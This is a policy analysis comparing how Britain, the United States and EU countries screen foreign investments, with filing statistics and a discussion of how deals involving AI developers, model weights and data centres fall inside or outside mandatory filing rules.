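### What rejected filings can reveal

British statistics do not show what share of filings were out of scope, and the number of rejected filings is only a rough substitute. Dechert reports that officials mostly reject filings because the parties withdraw them or mark a voluntary filing as mandatory, or the reverse. Officials rejected 37 filings in 2025–26, or 2.8% of those received. Even if all 37 had been mandatory filings for deals outside the mandatory rules, officials would have formally identified very few unnecessary filings.

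The true number could be much higher, because officials may clear a harmless deal without ruling on whether it was in scope. Such a filing would appear in the statistics as a cleared mandatory notification, the same as one the law required.

The low number of errors in British filings is compatible with a great deal of defensive filing. In its December 2024 review, the government took the low number as a sign that businesses mostly understand the rules. By March 2024, officials had rejected 74 of 1,994 filings, 18 of them because the parties had used a voluntary form for a deal that required a mandatory one, and had recorded 39 offences of completing a deal without approval. Firms that use the wrong form in this way or complete without approval are failing to treat a deal as mandatory, which firms that err towards caution do not do.

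The review's survey evidence is less reassuring. Of the 110 respondents who fully answered an earlier call for evidence, 55% said they understood which activities brought a company under the mandatory rules, and 25% said they did not. The group was unusually well informed, since most had been involved in deals that went through the process and 41% were law firms. The review notes that some of those who said they did not understand may have been thinking of other parts of the system. Respondents named AI among the areas that most needed clearer wording or guidance, and some suggested narrowing the AI category to exclude uses such as farming and medical diagnosis.

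### Call-in rates by filing route

A filing's usefulness depends a good deal on why the parties made it. The table below compares the filing routes in two periods. Because the published breakdowns differ, the earlier rates are shares of the filings officials reviewed and the later ones are shares of the filings they received, which makes the later rates slightly too low.

| Period and route | Filings | Called in | Rate |
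|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2022–Mar 2024: mandatory and retrospective | 1,471 | 72 | 4.9% |
| Jan 2022–Mar 2024: voluntary | 269 | 37 | 13.8% |
| Jan 2022–Mar 2024: not notified | unknown | 14 | unknown |
| 2025–26: mandatory | 1,135 | 42 | 3.7% |
| 2025–26: voluntary | 147 | 11 | 7.5% |
| 2025–26: retrospective | 42 | 1 | 2.4% |
| 2025–26: not notified | unknown | 6 | unknown |

Officials called in voluntary filings nearly three times as often as other filings in the first period and about twice as often as mandatory ones in 2025–26. (Dechert put the latest voluntary rate at 10%, probably because it divides by a smaller number of completed reviews.) The higher rate is to be expected, since parties tend to file voluntarily when they have some reason to think the government might be interested.

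Voluntary filings also wait longest for acceptance, at 13 working days against 11 for mandatory ones. The difference is small, but it means officials are slower to start on the filings they are more likely to call in. The longer wait also makes voluntary filing less attractive, because a party with no duty to file can avoid the delay by not filing. White & Case report that voluntary filings rose nearly 10% over the year, so the wait has not put parties off so far.

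Norton Rose Fulbright trace three of the nine final orders in 2025–26 to mandatory filings, one to a voluntary filing, two to retrospective applications and three to deals that nobody had notified. Five of the nine therefore concerned deals that the parties reported late or not at all, although mandatory filings made up 86% of everything the unit received.

The orders show that officials found some of the deals they considered most serious through their own searching. They do not show that mandatory filing is nearly useless. Officials choose which unreported deals to pursue, so those six call-ins were suspicious from the start, whereas mandatory filings are not selected this way. The filing requirement presumably also deters some risky buyers. The numbers are also tiny, with only one order for a non-notified deal in the previous year.

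That searching also finds buyers who ignored a duty to file. Officials identified 42 potential offences of completing a deal without approval in 2025–26, about one for every 27 mandatory filings, and 60 the year before. They imposed no penalties and asked for assurances that it would not happen again. White & Case report that nobody has paid a penalty for failing to notify since the system began in 2022. So far, the main risks to a buyer who does not notify have been a void deal and government action over it.

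### The deals nobody has to report

The December 2024 review tested for gaps by looking at the 51 of 123 call-ins that had not come through mandatory or retrospective filings. Parties had notified 37 of these deals voluntarily, and officials had found the other 14 by monitoring the market. If the regulations were missing an important activity, it should have appeared repeatedly among these deals.

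Asset deals, in which the buyer acquires something a company or university owns without buying a stake in the owner, made up 24 of the 37 voluntary filings and nine of the 14 non-notified deals. The review set all 33 aside because no rewording of the 17 areas could bring assets under mandatory filing. The remaining 18 deals showed no strong pattern, and the review concluded that the areas had no significant gaps. However, the government's experts said that AI and data infrastructure might include risky activities that the rules missed, and some respondents wanted generative AI added.

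This was a reasonable answer to the review's question of whether the regulations listed the right activities. But from a security point of view, the review's most important finding is about asset deals. More than a quarter of the deals that worried officials enough to call in (33 of 123) were asset deals, which no one was obliged to report. A sale of model weights, or a licence to run them, would also be an asset deal.

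In the review's figures, all 18 voluntary filings that involved academic research and led to a call-in were asset deals, and none of the non-notified deals involved academic research. Of the remaining asset deals, the parties reported six and officials had to find nine themselves.

| Called-in deals, Jan 2022–Mar 2024 | Reported by the parties | Found by officials | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
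| Stakes in companies | 85 | 5 | 94% |
| Assets, academic research | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| Other assets | 6 | 9 | 40% |

The parties reported nearly every deal for a company stake that officials later called in, though sometimes late. They reported only 40% of the 15 called-in asset deals outside academic research, a group that would normally include an AI company selling or licensing its weights. Fifteen deals are too few for a precise rate, but the difference is large, and it is what one would expect when the law requires filing for company stakes and leaves it optional for assets.

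All three percentages are also upper limits because, as the review acknowledges, its data exclude deals the government never learned of. The number of missing deals for company stakes may be modest, since buyers have a strong reason to notify the government when the deal could otherwise be void. Asset deals carry no such risk, so many of them could be missing.

The review provides very little evidence about AI. Four AI deals led to a call-in after a voluntary filing, but the review doesn't give the number that involved assets. None of the 14 deals that officials found themselves concerned AI, while seven concerned advanced materials. Perhaps no worrying AI deal went unreported in those 27 months. It is at least as likely that officials found none because market monitoring rarely picks up private software licences.

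More filings under the existing rules would not show how many deals are missing, because the missing deals fall outside those rules. Officials could better estimate the share of serious asset deals that parties report by running their market monitoring without first checking which deals had been notified. Suppose they identified 20 asset deals serious enough to call in, then checked the register and found that the parties had notified 12 of them. That would suggest that parties report about 60% of such deals. The estimate would be too high if parties are also less likely to report deals that leave no public trace.

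## How the United States ties mandatory filing to export controls

Britain received 1,324 filings in 2025–26, 86% of them mandatory. The United States has a far larger economy but received only 347 in 2025, partly because CFIUS, the American screening committee, reviews only foreign buyers. A narrower duty to file probably explains much of the remaining difference. Filing is voluntary for most deals, and the main exception is when exporting the target's technology to the buyer would require a licence.

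### From an industry list to a licence test

Filing in the United States was voluntary until November 2018, when the Treasury began a pilot programme that made some of it compulsory. The pilot covered foreign investments in companies whose critical technologies had a link to any of 27 industries, each identified by its code in the North American Industry Classification System. Parties to a deal closing after 25 December 2018 had to file at least 45 days beforehand, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations.

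Statistical codes are an awkward basis for a legal duty. The latest CFIUS annual report lists software publishers under two codes, and the parties usually supply the code themselves. An AI developer could plausibly classify itself as a software publisher, a scientific research firm or a computer systems designer. If mandatory filing were based on a list of industries, the buyer's duty to file could depend on which code the developer had picked.

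The Treasury replaced the list in September 2020. The duty to file now depends on whether the target would need US government permission to export its critical technology to the buyer or to certain of the buyer's owners, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Foreign Investment Declaration for Critical Technologies to Be Based on Export Licensing*.

A buyer first checks whether the target produces, designs, tests, manufactures, fabricates or develops a critical technology. The definition borrows from lists that other agencies keep for export purposes. It covers weapons, nuclear equipment, dangerous pathogens and toxins, many of the dual-use items (those with civilian and military uses) on the Commerce Department's control list, and "emerging and foundational technologies" that the government controls under a 2018 export law.

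If the target has such a technology, the buyer checks whether sending it to the buyer would require permission. Four kinds of permission count, according to CustomsMobile's *U.S. regulatory authorization*: State Department approval for defence items, a Commerce licence for dual-use items, and certain nuclear authorisations from the Energy Department or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Even a buyer that plans to leave everything in California must work out whether it would need a licence to take the technology home. The rule in the eCFR, the online federal code, extends the check to anyone with a large enough voting interest in the buyer, which makes it harder to avoid mandatory filing by buying through a subsidiary in a friendly country.

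Under a separate rule, a buyer must file if a foreign government holds a substantial interest in it and it acquires a substantial interest in a company with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. CFIUS can waive this requirement for an investor that has cooperated with the committee before and shows that its government does not direct its investments. CFIUS granted no waivers in 2025.

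The licence test leaves out many companies that the British AI definition might include because they "use" AI, such as a furniture retailer that licenses a chatbot but doesn't develop the technology behind it. The earlier calculation of when to file depended most on the firm's estimate of the chance that the rule applies, and export classification moves that estimate close to zero or one for many firms. A company that exports usually knows how the government classifies its products, and one in doubt can ask the Commerce Department. A start-up that has never sold anything abroad may not have checked, so it is more likely to file because it is unsure or to miss the duty.

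It is hard to tell how the new test affected the number of filings, because in 2020 the government also opened the short form to all kinds of deals. Parties submitted 94 short-form filings in 2019, 126 in 2020 and 164 in 2021.

### An AI developer with and without controlled weights

Suppose a French industrial group is buying 15% of a Californian developer of frontier models, with a board seat. American export control policy on model weights has changed over time, so the deal is worth examining under different assumptions about that policy.

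If the Commerce Department controls the weights for one of the reasons included in the definition of critical technologies, and requires a licence to send them to France, the French group must file before the deal closes. If Commerce controls the weights but lets companies send them to France without a licence, the group does not have to file, though a buyer from a country to which exports do need a licence would have to. British law does not distinguish between buyers in this way.

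*General Prohibitions*, from BIS, the Commerce bureau that runs the dual-use controls, provides that exports need no licence unless the regulations require one. If Commerce does not control a model's weights, they therefore create no duty to file, however capable the model is. A foreign company could then buy the whole developer without a mandatory filing.

A deal might still require a filing even if the developer's model weights are not export-controlled. One controlled technology is enough to trigger the duty, so the developer could be covered because it also designs a controlled chip. A state-backed fund might have to file because the developer holds sensitive personal data, which is plausible for a company with a popular chatbot.

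Leaving those other reasons aside, these are the results for an investor and for a customer who only wants a copy of the weights:

| Deal | Controlled, licence needed for this buyer | Controlled, no licence needed for this buyer | Not controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign investor buys control, or a minority stake with a board seat | Must file with CFIUS | May file | May file |
| Foreign customer licenses a copy of the weights | Developer needs an export licence | No licence or filing | No licence or filing |

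Because the filing duty depends on the export rules, leaving a dangerous set of weights off the control list removes both safeguards. A foreign customer can then obtain a copy without a licence, and a foreign investor can buy into the developer without reporting it.

CFIUS can still review the investment itself. It usually cannot review an ordinary customer licence, because the customer acquires no stake in an American business. The committee's annual study of whether foreign governments are coordinating purchases of critical technology also leaves out licences. Its agencies looked at mergers and acquisitions in 2025 and did not try to evaluate "licensing, contracting, or other arrangements".

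### The short declaration and the full notice

Parties can file either a short declaration or a full notice, whether the filing is voluntary or mandatory. The declaration is free, runs five pages and covers basics such as who is buying, what the target does and what rights the buyer will get. A full notice can carry a fee and requires much more detail about the buyer's ownership and the target's products, customers and government contracts. Parties normally send a draft notice for comment before they submit the formal one. In 2025, staff took an average of 5.35 business days to comment on drafts and another 3.44 to accept formal notices.

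After its 30-day assessment of a declaration, CFIUS can clear the deal, ask for a full notice or start a review on its own authority. It can also tell the parties that it cannot reach a conclusion from the declaration alone. They may then close the deal, but without the protection of clearance.

If the 45-day review of a notice is not enough, officials open an investigation of up to 45 more days, which they can extend once by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. Deals that involve critical infrastructure or control by a foreign government go to investigation unless officials decide that the deal will not harm national security. The President then has 15 days to decide, so the process takes at most 120 days unless the parties withdraw and start again.

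These are the totals for the past four years. The first three match the figures in Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*, and all the numbers come from CFIUS:

| Year | All filings | Notices | Notices investigated | Declarations | Declarations cleared | Declarations answered with a request for a notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 440 | 286 | 163 | 154 | 90 (58%) | 50 (32%) |
| 2023 | 342 | 233 | 128 | 109 | 83 (76%) | 20 (18%) |
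| 2024 | 325 | 209 | 116 | 116 | 91 (78%) | 17 (15%) |
| 2025 | 347 | 207 | 114 | 140 | 92 (66%) | 36 (26%) |

The remaining declarations in 2025 were 11 on which CFIUS could not reach a conclusion and one that the parties withdrew.

All of the growth in 2025 came from declarations, which rose by 24. But CFIUS cleared only one more declaration than in 2024 and requested a full notice in 19 more cases, so the extra declarations did not make the year's work easier. Parties may have begun using declarations for harder deals, or officials may have become more demanding.

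The totals also count some deals twice. Parties refiled 37 notices within 2025, and a deal that moves from a declaration to a notice can be counted as both. If all 36 requests for a notice led to one that year, the 347 filings cover at most about 274 separate deals.

Filing a declaration first is often faster than filing a notice, even with a one-in-four chance of having to file again. In 2025, notices that closed in review took 45 days on average, and those that closed in investigation took 83. With 55% of notices going to investigation, the overall average was about 66 days. A party that starts with a declaration can expect 30 days plus a 26% chance of another 66, or about 47 days in all. On these figures, a declaration saves time unless the chance of a request for a notice exceeds about 55%. This estimate is rough because parties tend to use declarations for simpler deals and because it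 leaves out the days before acceptance.

### How the safe harbour encourages caution

Clearance on either form gives the parties a safe harbour, which they can lose by, for example, giving materially false information or materially breaching a security agreement. An unreported deal stays open to review indefinitely.

Suppose the chance that CFIUS will pursue an unreported deal is 1% a year, and that a forced sale would cost the buyer $20 million. Over ten years, the chance of a forced sale is at most about 9.6%, so the expected loss could reach $1.9 million. If the power to review ended after five years, as it generally does in Britain, that maximum would be about $1 million. A declaration that costs $100,000 in legal work is worthwhile in both cases. Over ten years, it remains worthwhile even if the yearly chance of review is only about one in 2,000. Filing may also make the company easier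 to sell, since a later buyer's lawyers will probably ask whether CFIUS cleared the earlier purchase.

The filing data fit this reasoning. By the parties' own account, only 51 of the 140 declarations in 2025 were mandatory, and the other 89 were voluntary. Some voluntary filers presumably expected serious interest from CFIUS, while others wanted reassurance about a harmless deal. The 51 may also include some defensive notifications, because CFIUS takes the figure from what the parties stipulate, and a buyer unsure about an export classification can state that the duty applies.

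The 51 declarations are also only part of the mandatory total, because parties can file a full notice instead, and CFIUS does not publish how many do. It does report 166 cases involving critical-technology companies, nearly half of all filings. That number includes refilings and voluntary filings, so the mandatory total can't be worked out from it.

### What CFIUS does with the notices

Officials adopted security measures in 25 of the cases that began with a notice in 2025, or 12%. In 15 of them, CFIUS cleared the deal after the parties accepted an agreement or order. Some of the measures CFIUS uses would suit an AI developer, such as limiting the transfer of intellectual property and technical information, or allowing only authorised people to use certain systems. The French group in the earlier example could therefore keep its shares and its board seat without getting access to the weights.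 Such terms require monitoring, and at the end of 2025 the committee was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions.

Parties withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them. They usually withdrew because CFIUS had told them the deal posed a security risk and they wanted more time to consider its terms. Refiling is therefore mostly a sign of difficult negotiations and is weak evidence of whether staff have too many filings to read. Parties abandoned ten deals, seven over security concerns and three for commercial reasons. The President blocked or unwound two deals that began with a notice that year.

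CFIUS cleared 15 deals on security terms and the President prohibited two. These 17 outcomes equal 4.9% of the year's 347 filings, leaving aside temporary measures and conditions on deals that the parties abandoned. In Britain, the nine final orders in 2025–26 came from 1,324 filings, a rate of 0.7%. A much higher proportion of American filings seems to involve deals that warrant intervention. This is partly because the American rules leave out domestic buyers and internal reorganisations, and the two countries may also set different standards for intervening. The comparison can't show whether a larger share of risky deals is reported in the United States than in Britain.

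### Searching for deals that nobody reported

Because filing is mostly voluntary, CFIUS depends heavily on finding the deals that parties choose not to file. Its staff draw on tips from the public, referrals from other agencies, classified intelligence, press reports, Congress, commercial databases and companies that report themselves. If a deal may fall within the committee's powers and raise a security concern, staff ask the parties for more information. They can then request a filing, and if the parties refuse, any member agency can start a review.

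Of the thousands of possible cases in the 2025 search, 62 led to formal inquiries and nine to a request for a filing. In two more cases, the parties filed after hearing from officials but before a formal request. The search therefore produced 11 filings, or about one for every six inquiries. These were only about 3% of the year's total, but CFIUS describes cases that begin this way as among its most complex.

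CFIUS formally found twice in 2025 that parties had failed to make a mandatory filing, and it was still looking into other missed filings that companies had disclosed themselves. A narrow rule is easier to apply, but a buyer can still miss a required filing if nobody checks how the export rules classify the target's product.

Officials check one small group of deals more systematically. Every year they must study acquisitions by investors from countries that boycott Israel or do not cooperate fully with American counterterrorism efforts. The 2025 study used government records and a commercial database, PitchBook, and identified 13 deals, ten of them by Saudi investors. CFIUS had cleared each deal or examined it through its procedures for unreported deals. This comes closer to testing coverage than counting tips does, because the study starts from a list of known deals. But it leaves out database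 entries where the buyer's stake is known to be below 50%, so it could easily miss a Gulf fund buying 10% of an AI developer.

### What gave way when the money ran out

The clock stopped on every CFIUS case for 43 days, from 1 October to 12 November 2025, because Congress had not approved funding for the government. Two more funding lapses followed in early 2026. The last affected only parts of the Department of Homeland Security, but it stopped the clock for 76 days because the department is a member of the committee. The three lapses total 123 days. They affected some cases filed in 2025, although only the first lapse occurred that year.

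The official averages exclude days when the clock is stopped. Suppose CFIUS accepted a notice on 15 September 2025, with its 45-day review due to end on 29 October. If the clock stopped for 43 days, the review could run until 11 December and still be recorded as 45 days. The reported clearance of 67% of deals within the first 30 or 45 days is therefore accurate by the statutory clock, but many parties waited much longer.

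The deadlines stopped because agencies had no money, so the delay is not evidence of too many filings. The committee handled 347 filings in 2025, well below the 440 of 2022. The shutdown is better evidence of which work suffers when staff time is short. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) links it to fewer inquiries into unreported deals and to more refilings and extensions. Visits to check compliance with security agreements fell from 79 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

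The shutdown can't explain all of that, because it covered only about 12% of the year and site visits fell by half. Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* attributes lower figures for security agreements partly to the funding lapses, and notes that fewer new agreements also suit the administration's aim of speeding up investment. Still, searches could plausibly suffer first, because a filed case has a legal deadline once funding returns, whereas nobody outside the committee is waiting for it to open an inquiry into a deal it has not noticed. An authority with too many filings might likewise meet its deadlines but search less for unfiled deals, though the American data do not show that this has happened.

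### The Known Investor Program

The Treasury wants to spend less time on investors it sees repeatedly. In a request for comment in the Federal Register (2026), it reported that CFIUS had approved about 70% of deals in the first phase of review over the previous five years, and more than 90% overall. Under the planned Known Investor Program, a foreign investor would answer a long questionnaire before it had a deal to report, so officials could do much of their research on the buyer in advance.

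Gibson Dunn (2026) report that the Treasury ran a pilot in the second half of 2025 with a selection of frequent filers from different countries. Public comments closed in March 2026. The programme had not opened by September, when a US official expected to introduce it in 2027, according to Fitzgerald's *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (2026). The Treasury separately launched a new online filing portal on 29 July, according to Paul, Weiss' *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report Alongside Launch of Modernized Portal* (2026).

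The proposed entry conditions are strict. An investor must have submitted at least three separate deals to CFIUS in the past three years and expect to file again within 12 months. CFIUS must have cleared at least one of those deals or been unable to reach a conclusion on it from a declaration. A material misstatement or a serious breach of a security agreement in the past five years would disqualify the investor, as would being on any of several government blacklists.

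Joining the program would not guarantee approval, and the investor would still file each deal. Reviews would be faster because the committee would get a "head start", according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). In exchange, the investor would have to disclose information that Pillsbury's *Treasury Request CFIUS Known Investor Program* describes as going "well beyond" an ordinary filing.

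That exchange could benefit a fund that invests in America several times a year. It could also benefit CFIUS, because staff would not have to establish the same facts about the same owners repeatedly. But the requirement for three past filings gives a low-risk fund that has filed twice in three years a reason to submit a third deal that the law does not require it to report. Faster reviews should also encourage members to make more voluntary filings about deals that raise no concerns. The programme could therefore reduce the time spent on each filing and still leave staff with more filings to read. The Treasury could remove the incentive to file just to qualify by admitting investors based on their ownership and record, regardless of how often they had filed.

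### Precision and its price

The licence test is narrower than the British approach and easier to keep current. When an agency adds a technology to a control list that the definition covers, the reporting duty extends to investments in that technology without the Treasury having to rewrite its own rules. British ministers began to revise their AI definition in July 2025 and were still working on it in December 2026.

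Mandatory filing also shrinks just as quickly when export controls are loosened. The Commerce Department might leave a set of weights off its list to help American companies sell abroad, or because it thinks a control would be impossible to enforce. Neither is a reason to stop reviewing who owns the developer. A government may accept foreign customers using a model and still want to know about an investor who could influence which models the company trains next, or how well it protects them. Export controls govern where a technology may go, so a filing rule based on them is weakest when the concern is who controls the company.

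The licence test also does not seem to require a filing when a foreign buyer acquires a data centre operator that uses export-controlled chips, because the operator does not produce or develop them. Some of these acquisitions may still require a filing under the separate rule for state-backed buyers. Computing infrastructure companies accounted for six notices and two declarations in 2025, but CFIUS does not say how many of the eight were mandatory. Britain, by contrast, plans to extend its mandatory filing rules to every data centre run by a third party.

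Voluntary filings cover some of the transactions that the licence test leaves out. Chinese investors made 38 filings in 2025, and Cozen O'Connor's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report to Congress* notes that 33 were full notices. By the committee's count, only eight of the 38 involved critical-technology companies. The other 30 concerned data, property or something else outside the licence test, and some of them were refilings. Many of these investors probably filed because they expected CFIUS to take an interest anyway. A mandatory rule based only on critical technology would not have required most of their filings.

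That safeguard works when a buyer expects officials to find the deal and would lose something if they unwound it. It is much weaker for a small investment in a private AI company made through a fund with little public record. It does nothing about a foreign customer who licenses a copy of uncontrolled weights, because that customer has no ownership stake for CFIUS to clear or take away.

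## How European Union countries filter a growing number of filings

Each of the 27 European Union countries screens foreign investments under its own law, whereas a single committee screens them for the whole United States. A foreign company buying a group with subsidiaries in six EU countries may have to file six times, which makes EU totals hard to interpret. However, France publishes the number of reviewed deals that fell outside its screening rules. Britain and the United States do not publish this figure.

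### National decisions and EU comments

A cooperation mechanism has linked the national authorities since October 2020. A country that formally screens a direct investment from outside the EU notifies the other governments and the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The other governments can ask questions and comment, and the Commission can issue a confidential opinion. The country receiving the investment must consider these views. But according to the European Commission's *Fifth Annual Report on the screening of foreign direct investments* (2025), that country alone decides whether to approve, restrict or block the deal.

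Suppose a Canadian group is buying a Spanish company that makes sensors. Spanish officials may see the company as an ordinary electronics business. German officials may know that the company's main customer builds military drones in Bavaria, and the mechanism lets them warn the Spanish officials before Spain decides.

### Cases that never reach formal screening

National authorities handled 4,773 cases in 2025, up 52% from 3,136 in 2024. The total was 1,444 in 2022. The 2025 figure includes both requests from investors and cases that authorities opened themselves. It comes from the Commission's Sixth Annual Report of October 2026, as summarised in *Foreign Investment Control in France and in the European Union* by the French law firm Gide.

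Increased dealmaking explains little of the latest rise in filings. Foreign acquisitions in the EU grew by 4% in 2025, and foreign investment in new facilities fell by about as much. Wider rules probably contributed more to the rise. Ireland and Bulgaria began operating new systems during the year, and six other countries amended theirs. The increase was also very uneven across countries, with French filings rising by only 26.

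Of the cases they formally screened in 2025, authorities cleared 87% unconditionally and 9% with conditions, and blocked about 1%. Investors withdrew the other 3%. The results for 2024 were almost identical, which the Commission takes as a sign that screening is becoming routine rather than more restrictive.

These percentages exclude the cases that officials set aside before formal screening, about 1,850 in 2024, or 59% of the total.

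The 59% combines ineligible deals with others that may have been within the rules but plainly harmless, so it does not measure the share of filings that were out of scope. The Commission also notes that some countries declare a deal ineligible before formal screening begins, while others do so only after screening it. Suppose two countries each receive 500 filings, 200 of them outside the rules. If one removes those 200 at the start and the other formally screens all 500, the first reports a screening rate of 60% and the second reports 100%, even though both received the same number of unnecessary filings.

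### Sweden's first full year

Sweden reported far more cases than any other country in 2024, the first full year of its screening law. Authorities formally screened 41% of all cases that year, or 67% if Sweden is excluded.

The Commission's report gives no separate total for Sweden, but those two percentages imply a minimum. Authorities across the EU formally screened about 1,290 cases. Even if none of these were Swedish, the other countries handled at most about 1,920 cases, since 67% of 1,920 is roughly 1,290. Sweden therefore handled at least 1,200 cases, or nearly 40% of the EU total. By the same reasoning, at least 1,200 of the 1,850 cases that never reached formal screening were Swedish.

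The EU total was 1,808 in 2023, so most of the growth in 2024 came from one new law in a country with about 2% of the EU's population.

Two features of that law help explain the number. It covers a long list of "essential services", which the Swedish government extended on 1 October 2024, mainly by adding activities in information and communications. It also requires Swedish buyers as well as foreign ones to notify, although the authority can prohibit only investments from outside the EU. A Swedish pension fund buying into a Swedish network operator may therefore have to file even though the authority cannot prohibit the investment.

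Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) says many of the Swedish notifications were out of scope or harmless. BCLP's *European Commission publishes fifth annual report on FDI screening in the EU* treats Sweden as an example of how hard it often is, in a new system, to set a filing duty that catches sensitive deals without burdening everyone else.

Sweden's experience is strong evidence that a broad duty to notify can multiply filings very quickly. The evidence that these filings harmed security is weaker, because the EU figures do not show whether Swedish officials missed a dangerous deal or took longer to decide. Filings from domestic buyers may have some value, for example when a foreign investor is hiding behind a Swedish company. A much shorter form for buyers with no foreign owners would probably provide most of that value with less paperwork.

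### French filings outside the rules

In France, the Treasury reviews requests on behalf of the economy minister. The Assemblée nationale (2025) lists four possible decisions: ineligible for screening, authorised, authorised with conditions, and refused. Investors did not need to file the ineligible deals, so France comes close to publishing the true share of filings that are out of scope.

The 2023 figures in this table, except those in the last column, come from the Assemblée nationale. The 2024 figures come from the French Treasury's *Foreign Investment Screening in France* (2025), and the 2025 figures come from Gide.

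| Year | Decisions on authorisation requests | In scope | Outside scope | Share outside | In-scope approvals with conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 255 | 135 | 120 | 47% | 44% |
| 2024 | 337 | 182 | 155 | 46% | 54% |
| 2025 | 323 | 167 | 156 | 48% | 49% |

The out-of-scope numbers are what remains after subtracting in-scope deals. They may be one or two too high in some years, because the 2024 count of in-scope deals includes only those the minister authorised, and there were six refusals over three years.

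In France, nearly half of the decisions each year concerned deals that did not need authorisation. Total filings grew from 309 in 2023 to 418 in 2025, but that share hardly changed, which suggests that necessary and unnecessary filings both increased.

Some of these investors may have believed that they had to file, so the share is an upper estimate of defensive notification. But lawyers have plenty of reason for caution, because the French rules cover companies that contribute to the exercise of public authority "even if only occasionally". A software company with one small police contract might qualify, and an investor may not learn about the contract until late in the negotiations.

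Insolvency may be another reason to file when in doubt. McDermott's *Foreign investment in France* reports that a significant number of the 2025 applications came from insolvency proceedings. A bidder for a failing company has little time to research the company's customers, and a dispute over authorisation could prevent the rescue. The Treasury responds to such cases fairly quickly, taking an average of 20 working days in 2024.

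French officials attached conditions to about half of the in-scope approvals, such as requiring that a French company keep a portfolio of medical patents or that the target set up an internal security committee. Conditional approvals made up about a quarter of all 2025 decisions, including those on out-of-scope deals. In Britain, by comparison, the Cabinet Office called in only 4.4% of the filings it reviewed. The difference may be partly because French officials impose conditions for smaller risks. Still, France shows that an authority can receive many unnecessary filings and regularly find reasons to intervene in the others.

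French data provide some evidence on whether the unnecessary filings slow the authority down. Officials have 30 business days for a first examination and up to 45 more if they need them. In 2024, when filings rose 27%, they issued conditional approvals an average of 19 business days before the final deadline. They received 327 authorisation requests that year and made 337 decisions on such requests. In 2025 they received 384 requests and made 323 decisions. Withdrawals or a busy December could explain the gap of 61, but so could a growing backlog.

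Dechert describes a French parliamentary report of May 2025 that proposed a fee for each filing, though the firm expects no legislation soon. A small fee would probably deter few investors. In the worked example at the start, a £5,000 fee would raise the break-even probability only from 0.5% to 0.525%. The parliamentary report also proposed covering more sectors, which would increase filings by much more than the fee would reduce them.

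### Asking before filing

In France, either the investor or the French company can ask the Treasury, before starting a deal, whether the company's activities require authorisation. If they do not, a foreign investor can buy into the company without filing. A start-up expecting three rounds of foreign investment could ask once, and as long as its activities stayed the same, none of the investors would need to submit a full request.

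The Treasury gave 49 of these opinions in 2024 and found that 73% of the activities did not require screening, compared with 46% for full requests. The procedure therefore seems to attract the firms with the most reason to doubt that they are covered. It probably prevented at least a few dozen unnecessary filings.

Firms then used it much less. Requests for an opinion fell from 61 in 2024 to 30 in 2025, while full requests rose by 57. Skadden's *French Authorities Release 2025 Annual Report and Update Guidelines on FDI Rules* (2025) also gives the 2024 figure. Some investors seem to have skipped the preliminary question. Asking first takes time, and in 2024 about a quarter of the answers meant that the investor would still have to file. The new guidelines that the Treasury published in July 2025 might have answered some questions in advance, but this explanation seems less likely. Clearer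 rules should also have reduced the share of full requests that were out of scope, and that share rose slightly.

The Treasury has also published examples of businesses that should normally be outside the rules. According to Gide, they include:

- software for training, payroll, human resources or managing customer relationships, provided that the supplier has no customer in a regulated sector and does not host, store or transmit data;
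- software purely for recreation or advertising;
- data centres that offer only simple colocation, which means renting out space for customers' own machines.

Examples like these are easier to apply than a general definition, but their conditions can remove much of the benefit. An AI tool that ranks job applicants, for instance, is human resources software. If it runs on the supplier's servers, as many AI products do, the supplier is hosting data and cannot rely on the example, so an investor in that supplier must use the general rules.

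The French data-centre example is more generous and contrasts with British plans to require filings for every data centre run by a third party. A landlord who rents out space usually has no access to what runs on tenants' machines, which supports the French approach. But the landlord does control the power supply and entry to the building, which could matter more for a site full of AI chips than for an ordinary server room.

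### From national cases to EU opinions

The filtering continues once a country notifies a case to the cooperation mechanism. These are the 2024 figures, with approximate numbers worked out from the Commission's percentages:

| Stage | Cases in 2024 |
|---|---|
| National authorities handled | 3,136 |
| National authorities formally screened | about 1,290 |
| Countries notified to the EU mechanism | 477 |
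| Commission examined in detail | about 38 |
| Commission issued an opinion | fewer than 10 |

The mechanism covers only direct investments from outside the EU, while many countries also screen buyers from elsewhere in the Union. In France, about a third of screened investors are European. The drop from 1,290 to 477 therefore does not mean that national officials judged the other cases harmless.

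National cases rose 73% in 2024, but notifications to the EU mechanism fell slightly, from 488 to 477. The surge in Swedish filings therefore never reached the Commission; Swedish officials had already dealt with it. In a two-level system, over-notification at the first level need not overload the second.

The Commission closed 92% of the notified cases within 15 calendar days. For the other 8% it asked for more information, often about the investor's plans or the target's customers in sensitive sectors, and then had 20 days from receiving the answer. Other governments asked questions in about 10% of cases, and the answers usually settled their concerns. They sent comments in 3% of cases.

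Few of the detailed examinations involved AI. Of those that concerned critical technologies, 37% were in defence, 21% in semiconductors and 16% in aerospace. AI, robotics and all other critical technologies together made up the remaining 26%. These percentages almost exactly match a total of 19 cases, which would put about five in the last group.

Countries used the mechanism more intensively in 2025, according to Gide. The mechanism remains a limited check on unreported deals. The Commission can ask about investments that no country is screening, but it rarely did so in 2024. Three of the 24 countries with screening laws sent no notifications that year, and eight others sent fewer than five each.

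### Totals that count different things

Ranking countries by how many cases they handle or how often they intervene can be misleading, as the EU figures show in several ways.

Foreign buyers made about 2,380 acquisitions in the EU in 2025, according to investment data reported by Gide. National authorities handled twice as many cases. Part of the excess comes from filings by domestic and EU buyers and from deals that several countries review. In 2024, 19% of notifications to the EU mechanism concerned deals under review in two or more countries.

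The numbers of conditional approvals are also hard to reconcile. France reported 99 in 2024, while the Commission's percentages imply at most about 120 for the whole EU. If both reports covered the same deals, France would account for more than four-fifths of the EU total. At least part of the explanation is that they cover different deals, since the French number includes buyers from other EU countries and the Commission's may not.

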